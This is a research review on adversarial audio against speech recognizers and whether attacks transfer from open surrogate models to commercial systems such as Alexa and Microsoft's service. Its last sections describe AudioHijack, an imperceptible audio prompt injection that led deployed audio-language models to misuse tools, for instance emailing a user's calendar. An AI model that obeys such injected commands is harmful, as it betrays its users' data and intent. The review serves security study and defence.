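Before the attack, Li and colleagues compared their copy's detection errors with Alexa's, found them to be of the same order of magnitude, and concluded that they had a "high fidelity emulation". The comparison was incomplete because Amazon doesn't publish Alexa's false-alarm rate. The bigger problem is that similar accuracy doesn't show that the copy would respond to an attack as Alexa does.

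Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) distinguish accuracy from fidelity in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*. A copy is accurate if it does the task well, and it has high fidelity if it gives the same output as the original on any input, including those the original gets wrong. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), which covers the design of model-copying attacks, lists transferability as a third measure. Li and colleagues measured accuracy for both systems and tested transfer with one attack, but only inferred fidelity.

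Suppose the copy and Alexa were played the same 100 wake words in the test without music. Based on their recall, the copy would miss nine and Alexa would miss eight. Alexa's eight misses could all be among the copy's nine, or the two systems could have no misses in common, and their F1 scores would be the same either way. A researcher would have to compare the two systems' responses to each clip to find out which misses they share.

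Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) made that kind of comparison for image classifiers in *Attackers Can Do Better*. They trained copies on the original models' answers. Three copies that used the same architecture as their originals and 45,000 of the original training images agreed with them on 95 to 98% of the test images that the originals classified correctly, but on only 21 to 51% of those that the originals got wrong. The copy that reproduced the smallest share of its original's errors was more accurate than the original, at 96.7% against 93.6%.

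This result comes from pictures, and ordinary mistakes differ from those an attacker causes. But it is still a reason for caution when validating a stand-in on clear speech, because an attack depends on how a system fails. Li's copy was also less likely to pick up the original's failures, because Li and colleagues trained it on their own labelled recordings, not on Alexa's answers. An attack on one recognizer may not work on another even if both were trained in the same way.

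Words that wake a device by mistake could provide an easy test of a copy's fidelity. *LeakyPick* (2020) describes a test of English dictionary words on an Echo Dot set to respond to "Alexa". The device reliably reacted to 89 of them, and 52 of those were at least three changes away from "Alexa" in a simplified phonetic spelling. A researcher could play the same words to a copy and count how many wake it too. The automatic generator in *FakeWake* (2021) could provide more such words. A large overlap would be better evidence of fidelity than another high F1 score, but it would still concern false wake-ups, whereas Li's attack causes missed wake-ups.

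### Later rebuilt components

Researchers have kept building copies of components, mostly for systems other than voice assistants. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) describes SiFMimicEvader, an attack on synthetic-speech detectors in which the attacker trains a "mimic" detector to approximate the target. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against two research models, RawNet2 and AASIST. According to the survey, results can vary if the target's architecture differs significantly from the mimic's. Li and colleagues reduced this risk by following Amazon's published design.

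There is also evidence from deployed software. *SoK: Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems* (2026) describes a gray-box attack on Android apps whose developers had adapted publicly available models. The attackers identified the public model behind each app, built a model closely resembling the app's version, and succeeded against 38 of 53 apps. These apps were not voice assistants, and starting from the developer's public model gives an attacker an advantage over Li and colleagues, who had to train a network from a written description.

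*TransferBreaker* (2026) comes closer to speech assistants and directly measures how much a better copy helps the attacker. The researchers built the target recognizers by adapting two public models, Whisper-Medium and Wav2Vec2, with a training procedure meant to stop attacks from transferring. In four comparisons, the targets' word error rates were between 22% and 33% when the attacker used only the public model. The rates rose to between 41% and 49% when the attacker trained a copy with the same defensive procedure on different data. A higher rate means a stronger attack, so imitating the training as well as the starting model made the copy considerably more useful.

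None of these results updates the Alexa result, and the Echo has changed since 2019. Amazon claims that the chip in its Echo Dot Max improves wake-word detection by "over 50%", but doesn't say which older device it used for comparison or how it measured the improvement. If that is even roughly right, a copy of the 2018 design would now have to imitate a noticeably different detector.

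## Why do attacks tuned to one recognizer often fail on another?

Li's attack on Alexa was untargeted. Targeted attacks, which must make a recognizer transcribe particular words, usually fail on recognizers other than the one they were tuned on. The strongest evidence is an experiment in the 2020 survey by Abdullah and colleagues, who made the surrogate and the targets as similar as they could and still found no transfer.

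### Identically trained models

The researchers trained nine copies of DeepSpeech on LibriSpeech, a public collection of audiobook readings. All nine used the same training data and settings and reached a word error rate of 8%. They differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the network's starting parameters. The researchers picked 98 recordings that every copy transcribed correctly, then used Carlini and Wagner's method to make DeepSpeech output any of 11 other sentences, such as "open the door" and "transfer money to my account".

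The attack produced 17,243 clips. None of them made another copy output the chosen sentence, and the sentence never appeared among the other copies' ten most probable transcripts. Abdullah and colleagues then removed the last deliberate difference by training with the same seed, and again nothing transferred. (It is unclear how many models this involved. They describe nine new ones in the text but only one in the caption to the results.)

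To find out whether Carlini and Wagner's method caused the failures, the researchers repeated the test with projected gradient descent, which trims the disturbance to a fixed maximum size after each step. This method can continue after the surrogate already transcribes the clip as the target sentence, so they could collect clips that the surrogate transcribed with more than 90% confidence. None of 239,968 such clips, covering eight sentences, transferred. That total excludes another 64,293 clips for "open the door" listed in the same table.

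The clip counts make the result look more certain than it is, because the researchers saved many versions from each run. The first attack involved at most 98 × 11 = 1,078 different pairings of recording and sentence. Still, if all 1,078 were independent trials and all failed, the true success rate would be below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence.

This result further weakens the inference that a clip that fools Kaldi will also fool Alexa, since a clip can fail even on a second model trained from the same recipe and data. It also limits what other laboratories can check, because the original clips may work only with the original parameters. They can still repeat the attack on a model they train themselves.

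### How the same seed gives different models

Abdullah and colleagues blame the graphics processors (GPUs) on which they trained the models. A GPU splits a long sum among many threads that run at the same time, then adds their results in an order that varies from run to run. In exact arithmetic the order wouldn't matter, but a computer rounds after each addition. If it keeps three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Real rounding errors are far smaller, but each training step starts from the parameters left by the previous step, so the difference between two runs gradually grows.

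*Randomness in Neural Network Training* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured this effect on image classifiers. Five copies of a standard network, trained with every seed fixed, averaged 76.60% accuracy on the ImageNet collection, with a standard deviation of only 0.05 percentage points. Individual predictions varied much more, so copies with nearly equal accuracy could disagree about particular images. Software can force the GPU to add numbers in a fixed order, but in the worst case this increased training time by 746%.

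GPU arithmetic can therefore explain why two copies differ, but not why such a small difference stops an attack. Researchers also train image classifiers on GPUs, and targeted attacks often transfer from one classifier to another.

### Aiming for the model's second guess

Part of the answer is how far the chosen sentence is from what the recording would ordinarily produce. For a model *A*, a recording *x* and a chosen text *t*, define the margin as

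*M*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) = log P<sub>A</sub>(*t* | *x*) − log P<sub>A</sub>(*s* | *x*)

where *s* is the most probable transcript other than *t*. The model prefers *t* when the margin is above zero. An attack prepared on *A* adds a disturbance *δ* that makes *M*<sub>A</sub>(*x* + *δ*) positive. To transfer to model *B*, the same disturbance must also make *M*<sub>B</sub>(*x* + *δ*) positive, although the attacker never used *B* to choose it. If *t* has nothing to do with the recording, both margins start far below zero. If *t* was *A*'s second guess, *A*'s margin starts much closer to zero, and *B*'s probably does too, since both models learned from the same data.

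Abdullah and colleagues tried this easier case by aiming for each recording's second or third most probable transcript. In their illustration, the second most probable transcript of "Mary had a little lamb" is "Mary belittled a lamb".

| Chosen text | Low-distortion clips that transferred | High-distortion clips that transferred | Chosen text in the other model's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second guess | 6.5% | 40% | 68% |
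| Third guess | 3.0% | 31% | 63% |

Even with this head start, only about one low-distortion clip in 15 transferred, while high-distortion clips transferred about six times as often. Abdullah and colleagues explain that a high-distortion clip lies further past the point where the surrogate's output changes, so it can still work on a model whose output changes at a slightly different point. But a larger margin doesn't guarantee transfer. The clips from projected gradient descent were also high-confidence, and none of them transferred an unrelated sentence.

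### Taking a small recognizer apart

In *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2022), Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues looked for the parts of a recognizer that block transfer. They used ablation, which means changing or removing one part at a time, retraining, and measuring the difference. They began with DeepSpeech, but transfer stayed at 0% whatever they changed. So they built much smaller recognizers, with about 250,000 parameters, that only recognized the spoken numbers one to nine in one-second recordings.

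For each version, they trained five copies with the same seed and settings, prepared clips on each copy and tested them on the other four. They kept only clips that the surrogate transcribed with more than 99% confidence, and they did not separately limit the size of the disturbance. Both choices favour transfer. The last column below shows how much the copies agreed with one another.

| Version | Targeted transfer | Agreement |
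|---|---|---|
| Control | 42% | 92% |
| Learned features in place of hand-designed ones | 60% | 94% |
| No recurrent layer | 88% | 91% |
| One label for the whole recording | 99% | Not given |
| 30 words instead of nine | 19% | 87% |
| Sequences of four words | 4% | 86% |
| Pictures instead of speech | 19% | 92% |

The type of output made the biggest difference. Like DeepSpeech, the control outputs a character for every frame, so the attack has to produce suitable characters throughout the clip. If just the first few frames go wrong, "cat" can become "hat". If a clip has 50 frames and the chosen character carries over in each with an independent probability of 99%, all 50 carry over with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. This is a rough estimate, because some errors disappear when repeated characters are merged. When the model gives one label for the whole recording, only one decision has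 to carry over, and it nearly always did. This fits the success of Li's music against Alexa's wake-word detector, which also makes a single decision.

Attacks are also less likely to transfer as sentences get longer. If each word transfers independently with probability 42%, all four words of a four-word sentence transfer with probability 0.42⁴, or about 3%, close to the 4% that Abdullah and colleagues measured. By this calculation, a three-word command would transfer 7% of the time and a 15-word sentence about twice in a million attempts, even with a vocabulary of nine words.

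A larger vocabulary means there are more wrong words the other model could output. If a clip only makes the model miss the correct word, and all the wrong words are equally likely, the chance that the model outputs the attacker's word is one in eight with a nine-word vocabulary and one in 29 with a 30-word vocabulary. The copies also agreed less often in this version, which Abdullah and colleagues think explains part of the drop but not most of it.

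The recurrent layer processes the frames in order and carries a memory from each frame to the next, so a small difference in how two copies handle an early frame can affect everything that follows. That is probably why the layer blocks transfer, although the study measured only the effect of removing it. The replacement, a convolutional layer, applies the same filter to each short stretch of frames and keeps no memory.

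It is less clear why the hand-designed features, called mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, matter. A fixed formula produces them by summarizing each frame with filters based on human hearing. Abdullah and colleagues think the formula smooths the network's decision boundaries, which makes them harder to exploit. As support, they report that without the formula, transfer fell from 65% after 50 rounds of the attack to 57% after 500, a sign that the clips were becoming too specific to the surrogate. With the formula, the rate stayed flat. But this overfitting should reduce transfer, and the version without the formula still transferred better, so something else must explain most of the gap.

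The test with images helps separate the effect of the recognizer's design from the effect of sound itself. The researchers took images of handwritten numbers, joined each image's rows of pixels into one long line, and trained the same type of recognizer on them. Attacks transferred less often than they did with speech. When the researchers trained ordinary image classifiers of about the same size, every attack transferred, even though those copies agreed on only 89% of images, a lower rate than in the speech control. Random differences between copies therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the model's design determines how much those differences matter.

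### What a small model can show about a large one

Experiments on small models can reveal causes whose effects would not be visible in a large model. If a large vocabulary and long sentences are each enough to push transfer to zero, removing the recurrent layer from a large model can't visibly improve it. Abdullah and colleagues checked this by training several full-size copies of wav2letter, a recognizer without a recurrent layer, on LibriSpeech. None of the attack clips transferred between the copies.

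Their explanation predicts that result, but the result also means that they never observed the effect of any single part in a realistic recognizer. Removing the recurrent layer can more than double transfer between the small models, but it might not do so in a product. The percentages also can't simply be combined, because each version changed only one part. Some changes had side effects. For instance, the layers that replaced the hand-designed features made the network more complex. Each percentage is also an average over one set of five copies, with no range to show how much another set might differ.

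Abdullah and colleagues concluded that real recognizers would probably stay resistant, because the design features that block transfer also make recognizers accurate. Their reasoning is convincing for vocabulary and sentence length, since a general-purpose recognizer has to handle many words in long sequences, but less convincing for the recurrent layer, which many recognizers no longer have.

### Making the attack audio sturdier

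In a 2021 survey, Chen and colleagues disputed the earlier finding that transfer "almost universally" fails. They argued that the clips used in that work were fitted too closely to one DeepSpeech model, and that the robustness of the attack audio may matter more than the similarity between models. To test this, they reused Carlini and Wagner's method but simulated noise and filtering while preparing the audio, so that the attack would still work after some distortion.

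They chose ten everyday phrases, used a two-second clip of a song as the starting audio and saved 150 versions for each phrase. For five of the phrases, they obtained clips that worked on both the surrogate (DeepSpeech 0.1.0) and at least one other system. The table gives how many clips worked on the surrogate and how many of those also worked elsewhere.

| Target phrase | DeepSpeech 0.1.0 (surrogate) | DeepSpeech 0.2.0 | DeepSpeech 0.3.0 | Microsoft API | Microsoft website | Signal-to-noise ratio (dB) |
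|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| where is my car | 141 | 140 | 140 | 120 | 90 | 4.89–12.15 |
| how is the weather | 78 | 13 | 12 | 75 | 71 | 5.11–6.16 |
| open the front door | 59 | 10 | 10 | 13 | 11 | 5.27–8.5 |
| open the website | 69 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 3 | 3.85–7.3 |
| turn off the light | 92 | 0 | 0 | 87 | 69 | 4.86–9.27 |

The API is the programming interface to Microsoft's transcription service, and the website is the company's public demonstration page. For the other five phrases, the researchers got only fragments, such as "bluetooth" for "connect bluetooth" and "one one" for "call nine one one".

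A clip counted as a success if the phrase appeared anywhere in DeepSpeech's ten most probable transcripts or Microsoft's five. This standard is lenient, since an assistant would normally act on the top transcript. The leniency doesn't explain the disagreement, though, because Abdullah and colleagues also checked the top ten and found no successes.

Of the 439 clips that worked on the surrogate, 163 (37%) also worked on DeepSpeech 0.2.0 and 325 (74%) on Microsoft's API. But the clips for each phrase are successive versions from the same run, so the table is closer to a sample of five attacks than of 439. One phrase, "where is my car", accounted for 140 of the 163 successes on DeepSpeech 0.2.0. Of the original ten phrases, three transferred to the later DeepSpeech versions and five to Microsoft's API.

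The clips were also noisy, with the song having only about 2.4 to 16 times the energy of the disturbance. Chen and colleagues don't report a listening test for these clips, so it is unclear whether a person would have noticed the phrases.

Some of the results support their view that similarity between models isn't decisive. "Turn off the light" never worked on the next two versions of DeepSpeech, yet 87 of 92 clips worked on Microsoft's unrelated commercial system. Another possible explanation is that the disturbance was loud and speech-like enough for the song to actually contain the phrase, and Microsoft's stronger recognizer was better at picking speech out of music.

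Chen and colleagues' findings on timing are consistent with this. They examined the alignment of the word "weather", meaning which frames a recognizer assigns to each letter. The alignment was closer to that of a synthetic voice in clips made from one or two seconds of music than in clips made from four seconds, and two seconds of music gave the best results overall. They note that, in an extreme case, DeepSpeech can output "weather" from about 120 milliseconds of sound, which is too short for anyone to say the word. Another recognizer is unlikely to transcribe such a sound the same way. A useful control would have been to mix a synthetic voice saying each phrase into the same song at the same level. If Microsoft's recognizer transcribed that equally well, the transfer would be weak evidence about hidden attacks.

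The two groups' results are compatible. In the test with second and third guesses, raising the distortion increased transfer from 6.5% to 40% between the same models, which supports Chen's argument that the audio matters. But Abdullah's group started from speech, so the other model could still pick up the original words, whereas Chen's group started from a song. The groups also differed in loudness, target phrases and the use of simulated noise. Nobody can tell from these two experiments which of these differences caused the results to differ. A direct test would try both kinds of clip at the same loudness on the same set of identically trained models.

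Later work gives some support to both explanations. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) suggests that attack audio overfits the surrogate's architecture and features, but also that recognizers differ more than image classifiers do. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) tested software that cleans up speech and so has no vocabulary or transcript. Inaudible attacks did not transfer even between three published versions of one model, Demucs. When the researchers prepared the audio on two versions and tried it on the third, the attack lowered the quality of the speech but left it intelligible. They contrast this with earlier work in which audible attacks did transfer. Word sequences can't be the obstacle in this case, so the need to stay inaudible may be a separate obstacle.

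### Recognizers without a recurrent layer

The 2020 and 2021 experiments used versions of DeepSpeech, and the 2022 ablation used small models with a similar design. Many newer recognizers are Transformers, which compare all parts of a recording with one another instead of carrying a memory from frame to frame, as recurrent networks do. Some, such as Wav2Vec 2.0, also learn features from the raw sound. In the small models, removing either the recurrent layer or the hand-designed features made transfer easier. But newer recognizers still have large vocabularies and long outputs, and are often much bigger, so we can't predict the net effect from the ablation.

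Olivier and Raj (2022) tested some of these designs in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*. When they attacked two conventionally trained Transformers directly with Carlini and Wagner's method, the word error rate against the attacker's sentence was zero. The attacks failed almost completely when they moved clips between a Transformer and a recurrent model, with error rates of 96% in one direction and 108% in the other.

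Another pair of models had different output stages but shared a recurrent encoder, the part of the network that processes the sound. An untargeted attack carried over easily, raising the target's word error rate from 5% to 121%, measured against the words actually spoken. The targeted attack still had a word error rate of 86%, measured against the chosen sentence. Even sharing most of a network was therefore not enough for the targeted attack to carry over.

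Untargeted attacks don't always transfer either. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, used a Wav2Vec 2.0 model to create untargeted attack audio, then tested it on the small version of Whisper. All four variants of the attack left Whisper's word error rate within about 1.5 percentage points of its usual 4%. The researchers suggest that Whisper resisted the attacks because it can use the surrounding words to correct a damaged stretch, was trained on 680,000 hours of transcribed speech, and receives a spectrogram (a map of the sound's frequencies over time) instead of the raw waveform that Wav2Vec 2.0 receives. They didn't test these reasons separately.

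The main exception is recognizers that had similar pretraining on unlabelled speech. Olivier and Raj and *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) both found that even targeted attacks transferred between such recognizers. There is little evidence about other recognizers. *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* (Jin, Su and colleagues, 2025) still describes audio prepared on a single model as lacking transferability. But Olivier and Raj report no targeted test between two separately trained Transformers without such pretraining, which would be the closest modern equivalent of the nine copies of DeepSpeech.

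## When do results carry over from an open model?

Targeted attacks failed to transfer between the copies of DeepSpeech, even though the copies had the same design and training data. Some attacks do carry over from an open model, occasionally to a commercial system. In the best-documented cases, the two systems rely on the same faint parts of the speech signal, were trained on similar unlabelled recordings, or started from the same public model.

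### Faint sounds that recognizers rely on

*Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues, 2019) describes an untargeted attack on the early steps of speech recognition, which filter the audio and extract features. These steps are much alike in most recognizers, although recognizers use different networks. The attack removes the faintest components of a recording, on the theory that people ignore them and recognizers depend on them.

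The researchers tested seven systems. Three were open: DeepSpeech, DeepSpeech 2 and PocketSphinx. The other four were Google's recognizers for clean speech and for phone calls, Facebook's Wit, and a Microsoft Azure service that identifies speakers. In one test, they altered recordings of the 1,000 most common English words and gave them to all the recognizers except DeepSpeech 2. As they removed more of the sound, each one they tested eventually got at least 85% of the words wrong, while the distortion stayed below that of an ordinary 2G phone call.

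A test on DeepSpeech or PocketSphinx would therefore have correctly predicted that Google's and Facebook's recognizers were vulnerable, but not how vulnerable they were. In another test, Abdullah and colleagues altered a single speech sound in a sentence and scored how many words the transcripts before and after the change had in common, with 1 meaning a complete match. DeepSpeech scored 0.4 and Wit 0.36, while DeepSpeech 2 scored 0.7 and Google's clean-speech recognizer 0.78. DeepSpeech would thus have been a close stand-in only for Wit, and DeepSpeech 2 only for Google's recognizer.

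The researchers also calculated transfer rates, but they did so from the amount of distortion, without replaying the clips. For each recognizer, they took the average distortion of the clips that fooled it. The transfer rate from recognizer *f* to recognizer *g* is the share of the clips that fooled *f* whose distortion was at least *g*'s average.

| Clips prepared on | Google, phone calls | Google, clean speech | Wit | PocketSphinx | DeepSpeech |
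|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, phone calls | – | 78% | 83% | 42% | 87% |
| Google, clean speech | 13% | – | 65% | 22% | 70% |
| Wit | 6% | 10% | – | 14% | 52% |
| PocketSphinx | 21% | 74% | 81% | – | 80% |
| DeepSpeech | 3% | 7% | 31% | 12% | – |

These figures could be too high or too low. A heavily distorted clip may fail on another recognizer because the distortion is in the wrong place. Many clips with less than the average distortion do work, since the average is taken over successful clips, including those below it. The ranking is more useful than the percentages. Fooling a robust recognizer takes more distortion, and heavily distorted clips should also work on weaker recognizers. DeepSpeech was the easiest to fool, so clips that barely fooled it would seldom have been distorted enough to fool Google. PocketSphinx, despite its age, would have been a better stand-in.

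It is less certain that the shared processing steps cause the weakness. The researchers found the largest changes in the early layers of DeepSpeech 2, which learns its own features from a spectrogram. Networks may learn to depend on faint sounds whatever processing comes first.

The attack may also make speech harder for people to understand. Sixty-one people transcribed a recorded conversation over the phone and got 98% of the unaltered speech right, against 90% of the altered speech. The researchers reported no significant difference because they had set a threshold of *p* < 0.01, and the result was *p* = 0.024. The difference would have been significant at the more common threshold of 0.05.

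### Shared pretraining

The strongest evidence that targeted attacks transfer comes from self-supervised recognizers. In pretraining, these models learn from speech without transcripts, for instance by predicting masked parts of a recording. Developers then fine-tune them, or train them further, on transcribed speech.

In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj prepared 85 clips using two such models together, Wav2Vec 2.0 and HuBERT. Both had been trained on Libri-Light, which contains 60,000 hours of audiobooks, and then on 960 hours of transcribed speech from LibriSpeech. The researchers altered each clip so that the models would transcribe it as an unrelated sentence of similar length, and the speech was on average 30 decibels stronger than the added noise. They then tested the clips on 12 other recognizers.

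| Target recognizers | Number | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised, pretrained only on LibriSpeech or Libri-Light | 6 | 50–81% | 100% |
| Self-supervised, pretrained on other or additional speech | 2 | 20–22% | 100% |
| No self-supervised pretraining | 4 | 6–8% | 63–91% |

Targeted success here is one minus the word error rate against the chosen sentence, so it measures success by word, not by whole command. If each word independently had an 81% chance of coming through, a five-word command would survive intact 0.81⁵ ≈ 35% of the time. At 50% per word, it would survive about 3% of the time. Even the lower figure is far more than anyone had seen between copies of DeepSpeech.

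The two recognizers in the middle row make the role of the data less clear. One of them, WavLM, was pretrained on Libri-Light and two other collections, which together include all of the surrogates' pretraining data. The attack still got only 22% of the words through, so sharing pretraining data is evidently not enough for an attack to carry over. WavLM was also pretrained to remove noise from speech, which may have made it respond differently to a disturbance.

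To separate pretraining from other differences, the researchers compared versions of Wav2Vec 2.0 with and without it. One pretrained version, fine-tuned on only ten hours of speech, had a word error rate of 11.1%, and a version of the same size without pretraining had 11.3%. Audio prepared on a larger pretrained model scored 43% on the pretrained version and 11% on the other. The scores this time are percentages of matching characters, and two unrelated English sentences match on about 15–20%. Since the two versions were about equally accurate, accuracy doesn't explain the difference in transfer.

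But pretraining didn't guarantee transfer. The version fine-tuned on ten hours was easy to attack but made a poor surrogate, and attacks made with it reached only 13% and 6% on two larger pretrained models. Transfer also depended on a setting the researchers turned on while preparing the audio. They believe earlier studies left it off. Turning it on didn't make attacks transfer to recognizers that lacked self-supervised pretraining.

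Their explanation is that speech is full of redundant cues, so a recognizer trained only to transcribe can ignore many of them, and two such recognizers may learn to use different ones. A self-supervised model has to predict the sound itself, so it needs to learn nearly all the cues, and two such models should have more of them in common. An attack that has to produce a whole sentence depends on many cues at once, so it would benefit most from this overlap.

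Olivier, Abdullah and Raj tested whether demanding targets transfer worse, though they didn't measure the overlap, which they expected to be difficult. With five small recognizers trained on LibriSpeech, they tried only to add the word "But" at the start of the transcript, and this transferred 18% of the time on average. When they attacked image classifiers, transfer fell from above 30% to about 10%, roughly chance, as they tried to dictate more of the classifier's ranking of possible labels. These results support the explanation's claim about demanding targets, but they don't show that pretraining increases the overlap, because neither experiment involved self-supervised models.

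The claim also became more modest. Self-supervised learning is "the main cause" of transfer in the preprint's abstract, but "a major cause" in the abstract of the workshop version, *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations between Self-Supervised Speech Recognition Models* (2023), which also omits the preprint's promise of an explanation.

### Does it matter which relative is the surrogate?

Two 2026 studies of untargeted attacks help answer this question. Xie and colleagues trained a program to disturb speech while a person is still talking. It uses the first few seconds of speech to predict what comes next, then disturbs the next three seconds. They trained one version against Wav2Vec 2.0 and another against HuBERT, then tested each version on the other recognizer. Without an attack, both recognizers have a word error rate of about 2%.

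| Speech heard first | Prepared and tested on Wav2Vec 2.0 | Wav2Vec 2.0 to HuBERT | Prepared and tested on HuBERT | HuBERT to Wav2Vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 35.6% | 19.1% | 21.2% | 12.0% |
| 2 seconds | 32.7% | 19.0% | 25.2% | 3.9% |
| 3 seconds | 22.7% | 11.6% | 14.6% | 7.4% |
| 4 seconds | 20.6% | 9.1% | 15.0% | 6.7% |

Xie and colleagues conclude that Wav2Vec 2.0 is the better surrogate and suggest that its training gives it features that generalize more easily. Most of their results can be explained more simply by the attack on Wav2Vec 2.0 being stronger to begin with. A similar share of the added errors carried over in both directions: about half after one second of speech, 43–46% after three and 37–38% after four. The exception was the two-second test, where 55% carried over in one direction and 8% in the other.

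Olivier, Abdullah and Raj had earlier found the opposite ranking. Of the seven self-supervised surrogates they compared, the large version of HuBERT was the best by a wide margin. Their attack was targeted, and they could adjust each clip with access to the whole recording, so the best surrogate may depend on the attack as well as on the two models.

*Beyond Waveform Robustness* tested attacks on the same family using a surrogate from outside it, the small version of Whisper. Most ordinary attacks, which add a disturbance directly to the recording, had little effect on HuBERT or Wav2Vec 2.0. The researchers' attack instead changes a learned representation of the speech and then synthesizes new audio from it. It raised the word error rate to 75% on the surrogate, 53% on the large version of Whisper, 42% on Wav2Vec 2.0 and 40% on HuBERT. Human listeners transcribed the same audio with an error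 rate of about 5%.

The attack's representation came from WavLM, which is self-supervised like the two targets, Wav2Vec 2.0 and HuBERT. The attacker therefore had access to a model related to both targets as well as to Whisper, so the result doesn't show that a good enough attack can work without a related surrogate. The researchers didn't try a representation from an unrelated model, which would have shown how much WavLM contributed. They also didn't test the attack on a commercial service.

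### Versions of the same public model

A company can build its own speech recognizer by fine-tuning a public one on private recordings. Outsiders can't see the finished model's parameters, but they can download those of the public model. *TransferBreaker*, by Nafez and colleagues, measured how much this access helps an attacker.

They fine-tuned four public models (two sizes of Whisper, a multilingual Wav2Vec 2.0, and MMS, which covers more than 1,000 languages) on Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. They trained each of the 12 resulting recognizers on about 30 hours of speech from Mozilla's Common Voice. They then used only the public models to create untargeted disturbances, each at least 27 decibels weaker than the speech, and tested these on the fine-tuned versions.

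The average word error rate rose from 16.4% to 92.6%. The least affected recognizer, a Polish version of Whisper, reached 68%, and the most affected, an Arabic one, reached 110%. The same attack produced an average of 136% on the public models, so fine-tuning gave only a little protection.

The character error rate rose less than the word error rate, from 4.3% to 48.3%. Some of the word errors are insertions, and Whisper in particular tends to add text that nobody said. One version of Whisper transcribed a Portuguese sentence about a late train as a credit for volunteer subtitlers and a thank-you for watching. A transcript like that reads fluently, so the user can't tell from the text alone that it is wrong.

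The researchers fine-tuned Whisper and Wav2Vec 2.0 for Polish on up to 1,000 hours of parliamentary speech. Increasing the training data from 30 to 1,000 hours lowered the error rate under attack by only four or five percentage points, and it stayed at about 82%. They call the weakness fundamental, but their test doesn't establish that, because a large vendor could train on far more than 1,000 hours or change the model's design.

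Their defence trains the private model on altered audio, much of it prepared on the public model. It also keeps the private model's internal response to that audio close to the public model's response to clean speech. This cut the average error rate under attack to 27.8%, compared with 42.8% for standard training on altered audio. The error rate on ordinary speech rose by 2.5 points to 18.9%. If a vendor had used this defence, tests with the public model would make the product look safer than it is against an attacker who has a closer copy of its model.

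The first two rows below repeat the comparison from the discussion of rebuilt components, on Polish and Portuguese versions of Whisper and Wav2Vec 2.0. The last two rows cover attackers who know more about the target.

| What the attacker has | Word error rate on the defended recognizer |
|---|---|
| The public model | 22–33% |
| A copy trained the same way on other data | 41–49% |
| A copy trained the same way on the same data | 45–53% |
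| The recognizer itself | 55–61% |

The copy in the third row differed from the target only in its random seed, like the first set of DeepSpeech copies. No targeted attack carried over with those DeepSpeech copies, but the attack in the third row did most of the damage that direct access to the target would have allowed. This attack didn't have to produce a particular sentence, and both recognizers had started from the same pretrained parameters instead of random ones. Nafez and colleagues didn't test targeted attacks, so their results can't show how much each difference mattered.

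All of these tests used audio files, and the "private" recognizers were the researchers' own. Each result comes from a single training run because repeating the training would have cost too much. The rise from 16.4% to 92.6% is unlikely to be due to chance, but some of the smaller differences could be.

### Services that run an open model

Some commercial services are versions of open models. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* tested an attack called AudioHijack on two such services, Phi-4-Multimodal on Microsoft Azure and Voxtral-Mini from Mistral AI. Both are audio-language models that can call software tools, for example to search the web or send an email. The researchers prepared the attack audio on downloaded copies of the two models and then sent it to the services as files.

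They measured how often the model did what the attacker wanted. For behaviour in conversation, such as refusing a request or giving false information, three language models judged each reply and the researchers averaged the verdicts. For the misuse of tools, they multiplied three proportions:

success = *P*<sub>i</sub> × *P*<sub>s</sub> × *P*<sub>e</sub>

*P*<sub>i</sub> is the share of trials in which the model called a tool, *P*<sub>s</sub> the share of those calls with correct syntax, and *P*<sub>e</sub> the share of correctly written calls that ran with the intended name and details. On the downloaded Voxtral-Mini, for example, an attempt to read the user's calendar and email it to someone scored 0.63 × 0.97 × 0.96 ≈ 0.59. Most failures were trials with no tool call, because the model often output a request for confirmation before sending the email.

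Across six kinds of misbehaviour, average success ranged from 0.53 to 0.98 on the Azure service and from 0.52 to 0.97 on Voxtral-Mini. Unlike most transfer results in this field, these come from targeted attacks on commercial systems.

But the researchers sent the services only audio that had already worked on the downloaded copies, using 50 successful trials for each kind of misbehaviour. The rates therefore measure how often a local success carried over, not how often a new attack would work. For tool misuse, the success rates on the services were 0.58 and 0.65, and the local rate had averaged about 0.85 on both models. If the 50 trials were typical, a new attempt would succeed on the service at least 0.85 × 0.58 ≈ 49% of the time in one case and 0.85 × 0.65 ≈ 55% in the other. The true figures could be somewhat higher, since some attempts that fail locally might work on the service.

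Many attacks that worked on a model failed on a service that runs a version of it. Even with the right model, a stand-in can differ from the product in the text and settings around the model. The services describe their tools to the model in a format that outsiders can't see, so the researchers could copy the tool definitions but not the format. Replies also vary between runs because the models generate text partly at random. In a local test with Voxtral-Mini, more randomness reduced the attacks' success, most of all for tool misuse.

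The researchers had weaker control over the third service, Voxtral-Small. They attacked it with audio prepared on Voxtral-Mini, which has the same audio encoder but a language model of 3 billion parameters instead of 24 billion. Similarly, a targeted attack mostly failed to carry over between the earlier pair of recognizers, which shared a recurrent encoder. A shared encoder seems to help an attacker less when the attack has to make the target produce particular words.

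### What is known about a product's ancestry

A researcher who knows which public model a product was built from can choose a much better stand-in. For a fine-tuned version of Whisper, the sensible choice is the Whisper model it started from, even if another open recognizer is more accurate or more popular. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, audio prepared on Wav2Vec 2.0 did noticeable damage to HuBERT and almost none to Whisper. A researcher who tested Whisper only with that audio could easily have concluded that Whisper was safe.

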